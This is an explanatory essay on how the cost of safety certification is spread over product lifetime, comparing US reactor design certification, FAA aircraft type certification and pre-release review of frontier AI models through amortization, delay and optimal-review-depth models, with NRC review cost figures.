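# Spreading certification effort over product lifetime in reactors, aircraft and AI models

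## What a safety certificate covers and how its cost is spread

In certification, an authority examines a product against stated safety requirements and, if satisfied, records its approval. When a manufacturer will make many copies of one design, the authority usually examines the design first, because a design fault appears in every copy. The examination takes a lot of skilled labour, and whoever pays for it has to recover the cost over the design's useful life.

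That period varies widely between industries. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025), a reactor design's certification lasts 40 years. An aircraft manufacturer can keep building one type for 30 years. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable available, are replaced much faster. Judging by the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company released a new Opus model about every two months in 2026. If a safety review took the same work in all three industries, a reactor vendor could recover the cost over decades of sales, while an AI developer would have a few weeks before its next model needed its own review. Whether that justifies a shallower review of AI models, or only a differently organised one, depends on what the review covers and which of its costs recur with each new product.

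### What the authority approves

A company that sells a reactor design can apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a design certification, which approves a standard design by rule, independent of any site. A company that wants to build a plant can then cite the certification in its own application and rely on the reviews the commission has already completed. The certification alone does not authorize anyone to choose a site, build a reactor or run one. Each application must still address conditions specific to its site, such as earthquakes and cooling water, and the commission evaluates each plant's environmental effects separately.

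US aircraft rules split the work differently. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), provides for approvals at three levels. A type certificate covers the design, including the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes that determine the aircraft's strength, and the limits within which pilots may fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issues one after the applicant has submitted test reports and calculations and the agency has found that the design meets the requirements. The certificate has no expiry date and stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it.

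A manufacturer needs a production certificate to build the aircraft, which the FAA's *Production Approvals* defines as approval to manufacture duplicates of an approved design. For this certificate, the agency mainly examines the factory's quality system. Every finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, a finding that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. If the aircraft is new and comes from a factory with a production certificate, the applicant receives the airworthiness certificate "without further showing", though the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The FAA can approve each aircraft with so little review because it has already examined the design and the process for copying it.

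Copying a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces, yields an exact duplicate, so nobody needs to check each copy for conformity the way a factory's products are checked. But the same model might answer questions behind filters on a company's own website, operate software on customers' computers, or be available for anyone to download. A review therefore has to cover the trained model together with its safeguards and the setting in which people will use it.

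AI developers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer typically writes it before a major decision such as a release, and a reviewer examines the argument before anyone relies on it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example safety case. It specifies the model's size and training, who can access the model and how, and an AI assistant that monitors for misuse and refers suspected violations to staff. When the safety case expires depends mainly on how much the system has changed. The argument includes a margin for a year's expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once changes to the system use up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

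Most countries require no approval before a developer releases a model. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the framework as de facto licensing, but outsiders can hardly check that description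 without the text. The state laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, from California, New York and Illinois, focus instead on transparency, developers' own safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties that include notifying the Commission of the most advanced models, assessing and reducing their risks, and reporting incidents. A provider can meet all of these without holding a permit. Britain has debated going further. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called in December for independent researchers to have access to models before commercial release, and compared such testing with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The business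 secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement the next day. He worried that a British rule, adopted alone, could cut the country off from models developed abroad.

China comes closest to an exception. Providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing or registration with the internet regulator, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The requirement depends on a service's potential influence on the public, not on how dangerous the model's capabilities are. The procedure resembles reactor certification in one respect. Digital Policy Alert reports that an application that only calls a model already on file is registered with a local office, while the national body handles only the filing for the underlying model.

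### One-off and recurring costs

Some review costs occur once per design, no matter how many units the manufacturer sells. They include the engineering analysis, the tests, and the regulator's staff time spent reviewing both. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes how the applicant and the agency divide this work for an aircraft. The applicant drafts a plan for demonstrating compliance with each regulation, supplies the engineering data and conducts extensive ground and flight tests. The FAA decides which rules apply to the design, evaluates the plans, inspects the prototypes and oversees the flight tests.

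Other costs recur with each unit. Every reactor site needs its own licensing review, and the manufacturer must flight-test every aircraft it builds. Still others recur over time. Under the rules in the eCFR, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures and defects to the FAA, a factory must remain open to inspection, and an airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the aircraft is properly maintained. The corresponding work for an AI model is monitoring how people use it, investigating incidents, and retesting it when the developer changes the safeguards or connects the model to new tools.

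To amortize a cost is to spread a cost paid once over the units or years that benefit from it. Write F for the one-off cost of a review, N for the number of units and v for the recurring cost of each unit. The average review cost per unit is then

F / N + v.

If a hypothetical product's design review takes 1,000 staff-days and each unit takes 2 staff-days to inspect, the average effort per unit is 102 staff-days when the manufacturer builds ten units and 3 when it builds a thousand. Inspection accounts for 2 staff-days in both cases, because amortization spreads only the one-off effort. The same formula works for time, with N as the number of years and v as the yearly oversight effort. A longer product life reduces the yearly share of the design review but not the yearly monitoring effort. A short life does not justify thin monitoring, since a month of monitoring takes about the same effort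 whether or not a successor is on the way.

One-off and annual costs are not always easy to separate, as safety cases show. Safety engineers treat a safety case as a through-life document, which its owner starts at the beginning of development and maintains until decommissioning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that work on frontier AI has narrowed it to a justification for deployment, written once the model exists. If the argument only has to hold on release day, nearly all of its cost falls before release, and the developer faces much of it again with the next model. If somebody has to keep the argument true for as long as the model runs, part of the cost becomes annual. A certificate that needs renewal falls between the two, as a large cost that recurs at long intervals.

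### Effort, time and delay

People may call a review "heavy" because of the effort it takes, the time it takes or the delay it adds. Review effort is the staff hours and money spent examining a product's safety. Either the regulator or the developer may bear it, so a figure for review effort is hard to interpret without knowing whose effort it measures. Review time is the calendar time from application, or from first access, to the decision. Added delay is the part of review time that makes the product reach users later than it otherwise would.

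Suppose a developer applies for a review four weeks before it plans to launch a model, and needs those weeks anyway to set up its servers. Five testers start at once, work full time and deliver their decision on the last day. The review effort is 20 staff-weeks, the review time is four weeks and the added delay is zero. With ten testers over the same four weeks, the effort doubles but the review time and added delay stay the same. If there are five testers but they spend the first three weeks on another company's model, the effort is still 20 staff-weeks, but the review time is seven weeks and the launch slips by three. The developer then has good reason to complain about the delay, even though its model has received no extra scrutiny.

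Such queues do occur in aircraft production. A manufacturer may build aircraft under the type certificate alone before it has a production certificate, but the FAA must then oversee production more closely. The FAA's *Production Certificates* warns that limited resources may delay its inspections and approvals during this period. A larger staff would be a better remedy than less thorough inspections.

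Added delay is also the hardest of these quantities to observe, because it depends on what the developer would have done without the review. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, how much the 30 days of government access in the executive order delay a release. The review adds no delay if the developer is still preparing the release during that time, but it adds the full 30 days if the model is ready and the developer holds it back to make room for the review.

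### What to divide by

Amortizing the cost of certification means dividing it by some quantity, and there are several to choose from for these products. For a frontier model, two periods are relevant. Its time as newest model runs from its release until its developer releases a successor in the same line. Its service life runs from its release until its developer shuts it down.

| Denominator | Reactor design | Aircraft type | Frontier model |
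|---|---|---|---|
| Units built | Reactors built to the design | Aircraft built | No natural unit, since copies are identical and nearly free |
| Years of production | Years in which builders adopt the design | Years in which the factory makes the type | Time as newest model, as the nearest equivalent |
| Years in use | Operating life of the reactors | Flying life of the aircraft | Service life |
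| Revenue | Sales of reactors and related services | Sales of aircraft, parts and support | Subscriptions and usage fees |
| People exposed | Workers, and residents whom an accident could reach | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | Users, and anyone whom the model or its users could harm |

Much of the comparison depends on how product lifetime is measured. Frontier models compare worst when it is measured in years of production. That measure is right for some purposes, because it determines how often a new review falls due and so how many reviewers an authority needs. But it can understate how long a review stays useful, because evidence about an older model's safety keeps its value for as long as customers use the model. Anthropic, for example, still lists several older Opus models as active although newer ones have appeared. Service life can overstate a review's usefulness if most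 customers move to each new model as it arrives. It also has no clear end for a model with downloadable weights, since the developer cannot shut down other people's copies.

Revenue indicates only whether the developer can afford the review. A model that leads its product line for two months may earn enough to pay for a thorough one. The review's value to the public depends partly on how many people are exposed to the product, and a product can reach a great many people in a short time. Neither revenue nor the number of people exposed has a fixed relation to product lifetime, so a review that looks expensive per year may look cheap per user.

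All of these denominators are also forecasts, because the authority and the applicant do the work before anyone knows how the product will sell. The term of a certificate only limits how long the vendor can look for customers. A 40-year certification looks like the easiest of these reviews to pay for when its cost is divided by years, but if customers only ever build two plants, each plant has to cover half the cost of the design review.

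## How product lifetime changes the cost and the best depth of a review

A vendor pays for a review at the start of a product's life, with money that it borrowed or could have invested elsewhere. Because of interest, a dollar that the vendor earns in year 40 is worth much less than a dollar today, so later years contribute much less toward the review's cost than early ones. Dividing that cost by 40 for a product that lasts 40 years therefore understates the yearly cost.

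Lifetime also affects how much a delay costs, how deep a review should go and how often a developer should release a new product. Simple models help separate these effects. Their inputs are mostly invented, so they serve as illustrations and cannot be used to decide how long a regulator should spend on a particular reactor or AI model.

### The yearly charge

Let C be the one-off cost of a review, r the yearly discount rate and L the product's life in years. The vendor recovers the cost with interest if it sets aside the same amount A at the end of each year, where

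A = C r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L).

Banks use this formula for the payments on a fixed-rate loan. With C = $55.4 million, a figure from reactor design review, it gives these yearly charges:

| Product life | Yearly charge at 7% | Yearly charge at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | $4.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 20 years | $5.2 million | $3.7 million |
| 15 years | $6.1 million | $4.6 million |
| 2 years | $30.6 million | $29.0 million |
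| 1 year | $59.3 million | $57.1 million |

At 7% interest, extending a product's life from 20 years to 40 saves about $1 million a year, while cutting it from two years to one adds nearly $29 million a year. Even a design that sold forever would cost $3.9 million a year, the interest on the original sum. A vendor therefore gains little from extending a certificate that already runs for a few decades.

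The US Office of Management and Budget suggests these two rates for regulatory analysis, as Grennan and Town note in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), a study of how much testing medical devices need. The choice of rate matters most for products with long lives. The one-year charge is 14 times the 40-year charge at 7%, and 24 times at 3%. Interest hardly matters for a model that leads its product line for only 57 days, close to the recent interval between Anthropic's Opus models. Its charge is therefore roughly the cost divided by 57, or about $1 million a day.

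The formula assumes that sales start as soon as the review ends and then stay level. Aircraft makers wait longer for sales to start. In the 1980s, a US National Academies panel found that a large transport aircraft took four to six years to go from the decision to build it to certification and delivery. Manufacturers often needed 10 to 15 years to recover their investment, and sometimes decades if sales were slow. If a vendor pays the $55.4 million five years before its first sale, the debt grows to $77.7 million at 7% interest, and the annual charge over a 15-year life rises from $6.1 million to $8.5 million. An AI developer can charge customers from the day of release, so it avoids most of this interest.

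The formula also leaves out revenue. A charge of $59 million a year could ruin a small company, but it would be only 1% of revenue for a product that earns $6 billion a year.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 57 days and must hold each one back for a 30-day review, the longest period of government access envisaged in the US executive order. The review seems to use up about half (53%) of each model's time as the newest model.

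In that calculation, the review delays one model but not its successor. If the developer has to submit every model, the successor is late as well. Models finished on days 0, 57 and 114 reach users on days 30, 87 and 144. The review of the second model starts on day 57, while customers are using the first and engineers are working on the third. Because the reviews overlap with development, the whole schedule shifts by 30 days and each model is still the newest for 57 days.

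On any given day, users have the model they could otherwise have had 30 days earlier. This lag doesn't add up across models, so after ten models the developer is still only 30 days behind its original schedule. How much users lose depends on how fast models improve. Waiting a month matters little if successive models barely differ, but it matters a lot if each one makes valuable new work possible, however long each model lasts.

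Grennan and Town delay products in the same way when they simulate longer trials for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. Every stent that would have entered the market after the rule change arrives the same number of months later, while stents already on sale are unaffected. The makers of those older stents profit because the rule delays competing products.

A developer under review can fall behind an unreviewed rival in the same way. If the two would otherwise release equally good models on the same day, the review puts the developer 30 days behind. Here the ratio of 30 to 57 is meaningful, because the developer trails by about half a model generation. The rival loses this advantage if the same review applies to both companies.

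Overlapping reviews also require more reviewers. The average number of reviews under way is the review time divided by the release interval. With a 30-day review every 57 days, one team is busy about half the time. If each review takes 90 days, the average rises to 1.6, and the authority needs two teams for this developer alone. With one team, each model would wait 33 days longer than the one before it.

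There are cases in which the delay really does eat into a product's life or recur with each product:

- The developer cannot start work on the next model until the review ends, perhaps because it needs the same engineers or computers for both. Its cycle then lasts 87 days, it releases about four models a year instead of six, and after ten models it is 300 days behind.
- Only one model goes through the review, and its successor arrives on the original date. The reviewed model then leads for 27 days instead of 57.
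- Something outside the developer's control fixes the end of the product's useful life, such as the date on which a rival's model will make it obsolete.

Drug patents have a fixed end date. A US patent lasts 20 years, and Budish, Roin and Williams explain in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) that companies in many industries file at invention, well before the first sale. Each extra year of trials therefore leaves one less year of protected sales. They compare a three-year trial of a treatment for metastatic prostate cancer with an 18-year trial for early-stage prostate cancer. A company that filed its patent at the start of the longer trial would have two years of protection left at the end. A private company paid for the shorter trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the longer one.

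This seems to affect what companies choose to develop. Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 trials open to patients with metastatic cancer from 1973 to 2011, but only about 6,000 for localized cancer, where trials take longer because patients live longer. The length of trials probably matters, and not just a lack of opportunities in early-stage cancer, because the pattern did not appear among cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival. The study could not separate the effect of the patent term from that of companies' general impatience.

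In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), Rogers likewise assumes that approval delays shorten the effective life of medical devices. That is reasonable if a patent or a competitor determines when a device stops selling, but not if the device sells until its developer replaces it with a successor that faces the same delay.

An authority can also reduce the delay by starting early. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for frontier models based on aircraft type certification. The regulator would authorise training before it began, then agree on the requirements and the planned tests while the model was still training. Only the final tests and the decision would have to wait for the finished model.

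The remaining delay can also bring some benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker who both use AI. A public release gives both of them the new model at once, whereas a pre-release gives it to the defender while the attacker still has the previous generation, so the defender can start putting protections in place first. In the paper's analysis, the benefit depends on this gap in capability, not on how capable the newest model is. The same 30 days can therefore benefit the public in this way if trusted defenders use the model during them, but not if the model just waits in a queue.

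### How deep the review should go

A regulator should keep reviewing as long as another week of work prevents more harm than it costs. To see how lifetime enters this decision, suppose that harm accumulates with use. Let h be the expected harm per use without a review, in dollars, and U the number of uses per year. Over a life of L years, the expected harm is

S = h U L.

Now suppose that review effort e removes a share 1 − exp(−e/k) of this harm, where k measures how quickly reviewers find problems. The first k units of effort remove 63% of the harm, and the next k remove 63% of what is left. If each unit of effort costs c, the regulator wants the smallest total of remaining harm and review cost, S exp(−e/k) + c e. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best effort,

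e = k ln(S / (k c)),

provided that S is larger than k c. Otherwise even the first hour of review costs more than it saves, and the best effort is zero.

Suppose k is 100 staff-weeks and c is $5,000 per staff-week, so k c is $500,000. A product with a billion uses a year, an expected harm of 5 cents per use and a life of ten years has a total expected harm of $500 million. S / (k c) is then 1,000, and the best effort is 691 staff-weeks. If the product lasts only four months, a thirtieth as long, the ratio drops to 33 and the best effort to 351 staff-weeks. The best effort falls only by about half because the early weeks of review remove most of the harm and are still well worth their cost.

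For a safer product with an expected harm of $10 million over ten years, the ratio is 20 and the best effort is 300 staff-weeks. A four-month version has an expected harm of only $333,000. The first staff-week would avert about $3,300 of harm and cost $5,000, so the regulator should not review that version. A shorter life can therefore make the best review somewhat smaller or eliminate it, depending on how much harm was at stake to begin with.

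Total review effort, however, rises as product lives get shorter. If a developer releases 30 four-month products over ten years and each needs its own full review, the 30 reviews take about 10,500 staff-weeks, or 15 times as much as one review of a ten-year product. The series also leaves more expected harm. Under the formula, the best review always stops when the remaining expected harm is k c, here $500,000, so the 30 products together leave $15 million. An industry with short product lives may need far more reviewers even if each product needs a shallower review.

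Heavy use can fully offset a short life. The formula depends on the total number of uses, U L, so a four-month product with 30 billion uses a year should get the same review as a ten-year product with one billion a year.

The exponential curve is a convenient assumption, but estimates from the stent industry behave similarly. Grennan and Town used sales and trial data on stents to estimate how much testing beyond European requirements would bring the greatest total benefit. They assumed that each extra month of trials costs $1.6 million per product. In the version of their model where companies drop products that cannot cover this cost, the optimum was 16 extra months. Doubling the cost reduced the optimum to 7 months, and multiplying it by five reduced the optimum to zero. The logarithmic formula gives the same three results when k is about 13 months, but the fit is loose because the estimates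 have standard errors of up to 6 months. Halving the initial uncertainty about the quality of new stents also reduced the optimum to zero.

The formula does not account for harm that no amount of testing can find. If testing could reach only half of the expected harm, the ratio in the first example would fall from 1,000 to 500 and the best effort from 691 to 621 staff-weeks. The formula also assumes that the regulator will eventually approve the product, so it leaves out one of the main reasons for a review, which is that the regulator might reject the product.

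### Harms that a single event could cause

Some harms do not grow with time in use. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will hurt more people the longer it is available, but someone who uses a new model to make a dangerous pathogen needs to succeed only once, perhaps in the first week. If the release carries a fixed probability p of an event that would cause damage D, then S = p D, which does not depend on L. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 billion in damage gives S = $500 million, as before, so the best effort is 691 staff-weeks whether the developer replaces the model after two months or ten years.

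Which case applies depends on when the danger comes, not on how large the harm is. If a catastrophe has the same small probability each day, the total risk grows with time in use. At one chance in 100,000 per day, the risk is about 0.06% over 57 days and 3.6% over ten years. L drops out of the calculation when most of the danger comes early, for example because attackers rush to try a new capability or because anyone can download the weights and keep them. If the chance that the event has happened approaches its maximum with a time constant of 14 days, a model that lasts 57 days carries 98% of the risk of one that stays available forever, so retiring it on schedule does almost nothing for safety. A developer that releases many short-lived models may also take on the risk again with each release.

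*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of exponential curve to a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Its baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over about a decade and that spending can remove at most half of it. Under these assumptions, the best spending is 15.8% of national income a year. This result doesn't depend on product lifetime, because people would lose the rest of their own lives.

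Even so, the best amount to spend can be zero. In a rough version of his formula, Jones starts with what people would pay to remove the avoidable risk, about 60% of a year's income in the baseline, and subtracts a term that grows as the spending becomes less effective. The baseline assumes that spending a full year's income would remove half of the avoidable risk, which makes this term 20%. If the same sum removed only a tenth of the risk, the term would be 100% and the best spending would be zero. So a large harm from a single event justifies a deep review only if the reviewers have tests that can reduce that harm.

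### Testing until the evidence is good enough

A fixed budget is a crude way to plan a review, because reviewers learn as they go. If the first tests reveal serious faults, a regulator can reject the product at once. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, treat approval as a stopping problem, building on work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and each period of research gives a noisy signal of which. The decision-maker updates the probability that the product is good and keeps researching while it stays between two limits, approving the product at the upper limit and rejecting it at the lower one.

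As research becomes more expensive, the two limits of a planner who weighs everyone's interests move toward the break-even probability between them, at which approval and rejection have the same expected value. The planner therefore needs less evidence to approve or reject.

Their model does not include product life, but it is easy to add. If the gains from a good product and the harm from a bad one are both proportional to time in use, cutting product life to one-thirtieth divides both by 30. This affects the planner's choices in the same way as making research 30 times as expensive. In both this model and the logarithmic formula, a short life calls for less testing.

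The conclusion reverses for harms that come from a single event. Suppose a good product brings $100 million in benefits over ten years and a bad one causes a net loss of $900 million. Approval breaks even when the product is 90% likely to be good. If a shorter life reduces gains and losses in proportion, the break-even point stays at 90%. But if the loss comes from a single early event, it stays at $900 million while the benefits of a four-month life fall to $3.3 million. The regulator should then be at least 99.6% sure before approving. For this kind of harm, a short product life is a reason for a stricter standard because the product has less time to produce benefits that could offset the risk.

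The planner in this model pays for the research and makes the decision. In practice, a company often pays for the tests while a regulator decides. Henry and Ottaviani find that such a regulator demands more evidence than the planner would, because it doesn't pay for the evidence and loses only time by waiting. This stricter standard leads the company to give up on doubtful products too early. A regulator can do better by committing in advance to a somewhat lower standard, which encourages the company to keep testing. If research is expensive enough, society does better still when the company can make only one, final application and the regulator must decide on the evidence available then. When research is free and nobody minds waiting, a regulator that commits to a standard makes no mistakes.

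For harms that grow with use, a short product life acts like expensive research, so these results support a fairly lenient standard for short-lived products with modest risks. They do not support one when a single event could cause the harm, because a shorter product life does not reduce the stakes.

AI testers can apply the stopping idea to individual tests as well as to the final decision. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending an evaluation once its results are precise and moving the effort to capabilities that remain uncertain. The savings can be considerable, because some tests of AI agents use hundreds of dollars of computation on a single task. Faster results also give the developer more time to fix problems before release. A review with a fixed deadline could examine the risks that matter in more depth without requiring more total effort.

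Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as irreversible. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds a second phase in which the regulator keeps learning after approval and can order the product's withdrawal. This makes early approval safer if somebody collects useful data. Grennan and Town estimate that if ordinary use of stents were as informative as a clinical trial, no trials beyond the European requirements would be necessary before sale. In their data, the market learned practically nothing from ordinary use, and nobody was systematically linking the stents hospitals implanted to patients' outcomes.

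A short life also leaves less time to withdraw a product after a fault is found. If monitors need 30 days to discover a fault in a model that customers drop after 57 days, withdrawal can prevent at most 47% of the model's use. For a product with ten years of steady use, it can prevent more than 99%. Withdrawal is therefore a weaker substitute for early testing when products are replaced quickly, and it cannot undo an event that has already happened.

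### Review costs and the release interval

Product life, treated as fixed so far, can depend on the cost of review. Developers choose when to release a new model, and an expensive review is a reason to release new models less often.

Suppose that each release costs C and that an ageing model costs the developer g dollars a day for each day since the last release, as customers move to better products. On the tenth day the loss is 10 g, and on the fiftieth it is 50 g. If the developer releases a model every T days, its average cost per day is

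C / T + g T / 2.

The first term falls as releases become rarer, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when

T = √(2C / g).

With g = $40,000, the cheapest interval is 50 days if a review costs $50 million and 100 days if it costs $200 million. Because the interval doubles when the review cost quadruples, the review cost per day only doubles, from $1 million to $2 million. Dividing $200 million by the old 50-day life would give $4 million a day, which overstates the burden because the developer would switch to the longer interval.

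Ford Whitman Harris, an American production engineer, derived the same square root in 1913 for a business deciding how much stock to order at a time. Each order has a fixed cost, which favours large orders, but storing stock also costs money, which favours small ones. In the version for AI models, the review replaces the fixed cost of an order, and the model's ageing replaces the storage cost.

The daily cost rises only modestly when the release interval differs from the best one. With a $50 million review, releasing every 25 days or every 100 days costs $2.5 million a day, compared with a minimum of $2 million. A developer could therefore follow a rather different schedule for other reasons, such as a rival's launch, without losing much.

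By the same calculation, if every finished model waits 30 days for approval, it is already 30 days old when users get it, which costs another $1.2 million a day, more than the $1 million a day for the review itself. The wait does not change the best interval, because the developer loses the same amount each day whatever schedule it chooses. Cutting the wait by 15 days would save $600,000 a day, or $30 million over the 50 days until the next release. A developer would gain by paying up to that amount for extra reviewers, even if they only finished the same work sooner.

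In the example, the review is the only fixed cost of a release, which exaggerates its effect on the best interval. Training and launching a model also cost money. If these came to $450 million, the best interval would be 158 days with a $50 million review and 180 days with a $200 million one. Quadrupling the review cost would lengthen the interval by 14% instead of 100%. Progress may also come in jumps instead of at a steady rate, and a rival's release can suddenly make a model seem outdated.

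Some evidence suggests that review costs affect how often new products appear. Rogers studied types of medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration moved from its strictest class to the middle one. He cites a survey in which companies put the average cost of approval at $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one. By the square-root formula, a company should respond to that reduction by releasing new products about 77% more often. Patent filings and applications to the agency rose by 140% to 315% compared with similar devices. Much of the difference may come from new companies, which the formula leaves out, since the number of first-time entrants rose by 600%. The middle class also has lighter testing requirements, so cost was not the only thing that changed.

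Longer intervals between releases in turn justify deeper reviews. If a costly review leads a developer to keep each model for 100 days instead of 50, each model has twice as many uses before its successor arrives. In the earlier example with k at 100 staff-weeks, that doubling raises the best effort by 69 staff-weeks per model. If reviews slow the pace of releases, a regulator that bases its reviews on the current pace will therefore underestimate how much review each model should get.

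## Reactor designs: long reviews and few reactors built

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) notes that the agency has certified only seven reactor designs since the mid-1990s, and that US utilities have completed only two reactors to any of them. Most of the designs never found a customer, though their certificates gave vendors years to look for one. In principle, certification effort is easier to spread over the lifetime of a reactor design than over that of an aircraft or an AI model, because a certificate lasts 40 years, each reactor costs billions of dollars, and a vendor can sell one design to many utilities.

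### How one review is meant to serve many plants

After a vendor submits its design, NRC staff question its engineers, audit its calculations and run some of their own. The staff then write a safety evaluation, which a panel of outside experts examines. The public can comment before the commission adopts the certification as a federal regulation.

To build a certified design, a utility applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, and cites the regulation that certified the design. The NRC then reviews the site but treats the design questions as settled. This is called "issue finality" in the NRC's rules, under which the commission can change a certified design only on listed grounds, for example when public safety requires it. The utility may depart from the design, though some departures need a licence amendment or an exemption.

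In the earlier formula, F / N + v, the vendor pays a large F to reduce v for every utility, usually before it knows N, and risks N being small. A utility can avoid this risk by submitting an uncertified design with its own plant application, because then nobody pays for a review until there is a plant to build.

Some recent builders have obtained construction permits without a certified design. In *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the agency announced a permit for the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project after a 14-month review, although the design is not certified. The permit announced in *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years for High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor* (2026) is for a type of reactor that the NRC has never certified.

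### What the reviews cost

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) gives figures for seven reviews. The institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, wrote the report to argue for leaner reviews, but the costs come from a letter that the NRC's chairman sent to a senator in 2015. The institute converted them to 2017 dollars using a single year's prices for each review, so they are approximate.

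| Design | Application | Outcome | Review time | NRC review cost (2017 dollars) | US reactors completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1987 | Certified 1997 | 9.6 years | $32.1 million | 0 |
| System 80+ | 1989 | Certified 1997, since expired | 8.2 years | $24.1 million | 0 |
| AP600 | 1992 | Certified 1999, since expired | 7.5 years | $41.0 million | 0 |
| AP1000 | 2002 | Certified 2006, amended 2011 | 8.4 years, with the amendment | $55.4 million, with the amendment | 2 |
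| ESBWR | 2005 | Certified 2014 | 9.1 years | $78.4 million | 0 |
| U.S. EPR | 2007 | Suspended 2015 | 7.2 years | $90.6 million | 0 |
| U.S. APWR | 2007 | Never certified | 7.3 years by April 2015 | $94.8 million by April 2015 | 0 |

These are the NRC's own costs, which it charges to the applicant as fees. They exclude the applicant's spending on engineers, tests and paperwork, which can be far higher. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, has said it spent over $500 million preparing its first application, though part of that went into designing the reactor, which the company had to do anyway.

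Review time hardly changed from one certified design to the next, but review effort grew a great deal. The NRC spent about $2.9 million a year on System 80+ and $8.6 million a year on the ESBWR. In the institute's inflation-adjusted figures, the most expensive review cost 3.9 times as much as the cheapest, so its claim that costs have more than quadrupled since the late 1990s is slightly too strong.

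The institute blames the NRC's staff, who in its view ask for more detail than a safety finding needs and reopen matters the agency has already approved. Its main example is NuScale's first design, which has a third as many safety systems as a large conventional reactor. The NRC forecast that the review would cost $40 million. By 2018 NuScale expected to pay $55 million to $65 million, on top of $12 million in fees for eight years of discussions before it applied.

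In their account of that review, NRC staff accepted some of the criticism. Reviewers did not always know how much their topic mattered to the safety of the whole reactor, and the agency could not track its spending against its progress. But the staff also attributed much of the extra work to the applicant. When NuScale applied in December 2016, it had not finished designing the piping or testing a new valve system for emergency cooling. The tests led to design changes during the review, which the staff then had to examine. A high fee can therefore result from a thorough review, an inefficient regulator, or an unfinished design.

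NuScale's review also shows that a shorter review can take just as much effort. The staff kept to a 42-month schedule, less than half the time the AP1000 review took, but the expected fee was about the same as the AP1000's or slightly higher.

### The cost per reactor built

Both completed reactors are Westinghouse AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Unit 3 entered service in 2023 and Unit 4 in 2024, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment* (2026). Dividing the AP1000's review cost between them gives $27.7 million per reactor.

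That figure understates the average cost because it leaves out the designs that nobody built. The five certified designs in the table cost $231 million to review, or $115.5 million for each completed reactor. Including the two unfinished reviews raises the average to $208 million. The NRC has since certified NuScale's first design and the Korean APR1400, but utilities have built neither in the United States, so the true average is higher still.

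Many of the site reviews also led to no working reactor. By 2022 the NRC had completed its review of licence applications for 14 new units. Besides the Vogtle pair, construction got well under way on only two of them, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, and the owners abandoned both. NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists five companies with licences for eight units, six of which have not been built. If the owners had finished the Summer reactors, the AP1000's review cost would have been $13.9 million per US reactor, half the current figure.

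Counting reactors abroad lowers the average cost per reactor, at least for the AP1000. World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) reports that Westinghouse counts four in operation in China and 12 under construction. Including the four in operation lowers the average to $9.2 million, and including all 16 lowers it to $3.1 million.

These reactors should count only in part, because a US certificate has no legal force in China. The Chinese regulator must license each plant itself, and Chinese companies have adapted the design to local suppliers. The certificate may still save a foreign regulator some work, or help the vendor make a sale. In World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*, Dan Lipman of Westinghouse says that the certificate gives regulators abroad an established design that has already met strict safety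 standards. But other countries have built reactors without waiting for American approval. Japan had an ABWR in commercial operation in 1996, the year before the US certified the design.

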